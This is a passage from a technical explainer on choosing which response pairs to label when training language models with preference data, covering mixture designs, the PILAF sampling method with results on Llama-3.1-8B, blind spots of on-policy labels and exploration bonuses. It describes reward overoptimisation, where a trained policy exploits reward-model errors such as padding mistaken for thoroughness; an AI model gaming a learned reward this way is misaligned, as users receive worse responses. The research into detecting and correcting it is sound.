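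A developer can ease this conflict by pairing a response from the trained policy with one from another source. Suppose annotators compare the policy's response at $x = 1$ with a reference response at $x = 0$. The first fit predicts that the longer one wins 73% of the time, but people choose it only 38% of the time. About 18 labels give a 90% chance of detecting this error at the 5% level. For a pair at $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1$, the predicted rate is 52% and the true rate is 45%, so the same test takes about 520 labels.

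Kim and colleagues propose a different compromise, sampling half of the responses from the current policy and half from a version of the G-optimal design adapted to preferences. If the model is right, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on $C$. This is still a mixture design, with the trained policy supplying the representative part, so it helps as little as the earlier mixtures did in the length example if the developer still fits a straight line.

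### PILAF

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a sampling rule from the way DPO learns. For each pair, the size of the update depends on $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta^*$ is the true reward gap and $\Delta$ the learned one. When the two gaps are close, this is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta)(\Delta^* - \Delta)$. The gradient of the true objective depends on $\Delta^* - \Delta$ without the factor $\sigma'(\Delta)$. Because this factor is small when the learned gap is large, ordinary on-policy sampling gives too little weight to pairs with large learned gaps.

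The exact version of PILAF samples each pair with probability proportional to $\pi(y)\pi(y')/\sigma'(\Delta)$, which cancels the unwanted factor. The practical version is simpler:

1. For half of the pairs, draw both responses from the current policy $\pi$.
2. For the other half, draw one response from a policy proportional to $\pi\,(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$ and the other from one proportional to $\pi\,(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^{-\beta}$, applying the formula token by token.

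The first altered policy moves slightly further in the direction training has already taken, and the second moves part of the way back towards the reference. In the length example with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learned slope of 1, the current policy averages 0.1 and the altered policies average 0.11 and 0.09. This barely increases the difference between the responses in a pair, though the changes can add up over the many tokens of a long response.

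Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic-HH and used a strong reward model instead of annotators. The table gives the final reward minus the KL penalty, so higher is better. In the iterated setting, labels arrive in large batches, and all methods start from the same first-round policy. In the online setting, new labels arrive at every training step.

| How the two responses are drawn | Iterated DPO | Online DPO |
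|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, by learned reward | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference, with an optimistic loss | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the iterated setting, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training and labelling. Generating its pairs takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling, which is a small increase if people supply the labels. Feng and colleagues also started online training from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset. With ordinary sampling, the policy moved quickly away from the reference policy for less and less reward. With PILAF, training was unsteady at first but ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence.

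The proof that PILAF is statistically efficient assumes that the true reward lies in the model class, though the gradient argument doesn't. The approximation behind the gradient argument is also worst where the learned reward gap is far from the true one, as it is in a blind spot.

### What on-policy labels miss

On-policy sampling finds overrated responses much more easily than underrated ones. Suppose the best policy would write a certain good response once in 1,000 samples, but the reward model underrates it by one unit. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy writes it about once in 22 million samples. Even 100,000 on-policy pairs have only about a 1% chance of including it. Without it, the labels can correct its score only if the reward model generalises from other responses. The starting policy may also rarely write this response. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that when the starting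 policy almost never produces the best response, any learner that begins by sampling from it may need an enormous number of samples.

The labels also arrive late, because a policy has to exploit an error before its outputs can reveal it. Anyone using the policy in the meantime gets the bad responses. Gauthier and colleagues describe a cycle in which retraining corrects one overrated region after the policy has moved towards another.

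Overoptimisation can be hard to undo. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from the previous round's policy did not recover after overoptimising again in the second round, partly because their responses had become less varied. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it discarded what earlier rounds had achieved.

Gauthier and colleagues try to make the policy account for the correction in advance. When choosing among candidate responses, their method adds to each learned reward an estimate of how retraining on that response would change its reward. An overrated response then gets a lower score before anyone labels it. The practical version estimates this change from the difference between the last two reward models. On a test of truthfulness, a small Llama model trained this way beat ordinary iterated training in 54.6%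 of comparisons, excluding ties. A version with access to the labelling model's true preferences won 63.2%, but a developer wouldn't have those preferences for unlabelled responses. They trained each version with only one random seed.

None of this helps if the annotators make the same mistake as the reward model. If they mistake padding for thoroughness and choose as though the reward were $x$, the labels on pairs near $x = 1$ fit the slope of 1 in every round. Kim and colleagues note that when the labels don't follow the true preferences, the learned preferences converge to the labeller's. The experiments by Feng and Wolf and their colleagues couldn't show this failure, because the same model supplied the labels and the final scores. Kim and colleagues used a separate judge, which makes their gains more convincing.

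### Exploration bonuses

A developer can look for underrated responses by adding an uncertainty bonus, so that the policy samples responses that might be good as well as those that already score highly. The sampling score is $\hat r(y) + c\,u(y)$, where $\hat r(y)$ is the predicted reward, $u(y)$ is its uncertainty, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is meant to collect useful labels, whereas pessimism subtracts a similar term to make the final policy safe.

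In the length example, the bonus is useless when the reward model is a straight line, because the bonus sends the policy back to the two ends, where the line's uncertainty is largest.

It works if the candidate rewards include curves, such as the earlier family $x + c(1 - x^2)$, where $c$ is now the curvature. If the developer allows curvatures from 0 to 3, the response that could beat the longest one by the most is at $x = 1/6$. Under the most optimistic reward, it would win 89% of the time, but annotators choose it only 65% of the time. Those labels bring the estimated curvature down to its true value of 1.5, and the next policy can move towards $x = 1/3$.

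Overestimating the possible curvature therefore only uses some extra labels, because those labels correct the overestimate. With pessimism and a fixed dataset, the overestimate would have remained. But if the developer allows only curvatures below 0.5, no response looks better than the longest one, and the bonus never leads the policy to the middle of the range.

For language models, the bonus is hard to compute. Kim and colleagues remark that methods of this kind often require optimising complex and impractical objectives. One of the simpler methods, by Xie and colleagues, changes the DPO loss to encourage optimism. It is in the third row of the PILAF table, and came second in the iterated setting and last in the online setting. It also draws one response in each pair from the reference policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the optimism from that of the pairing.
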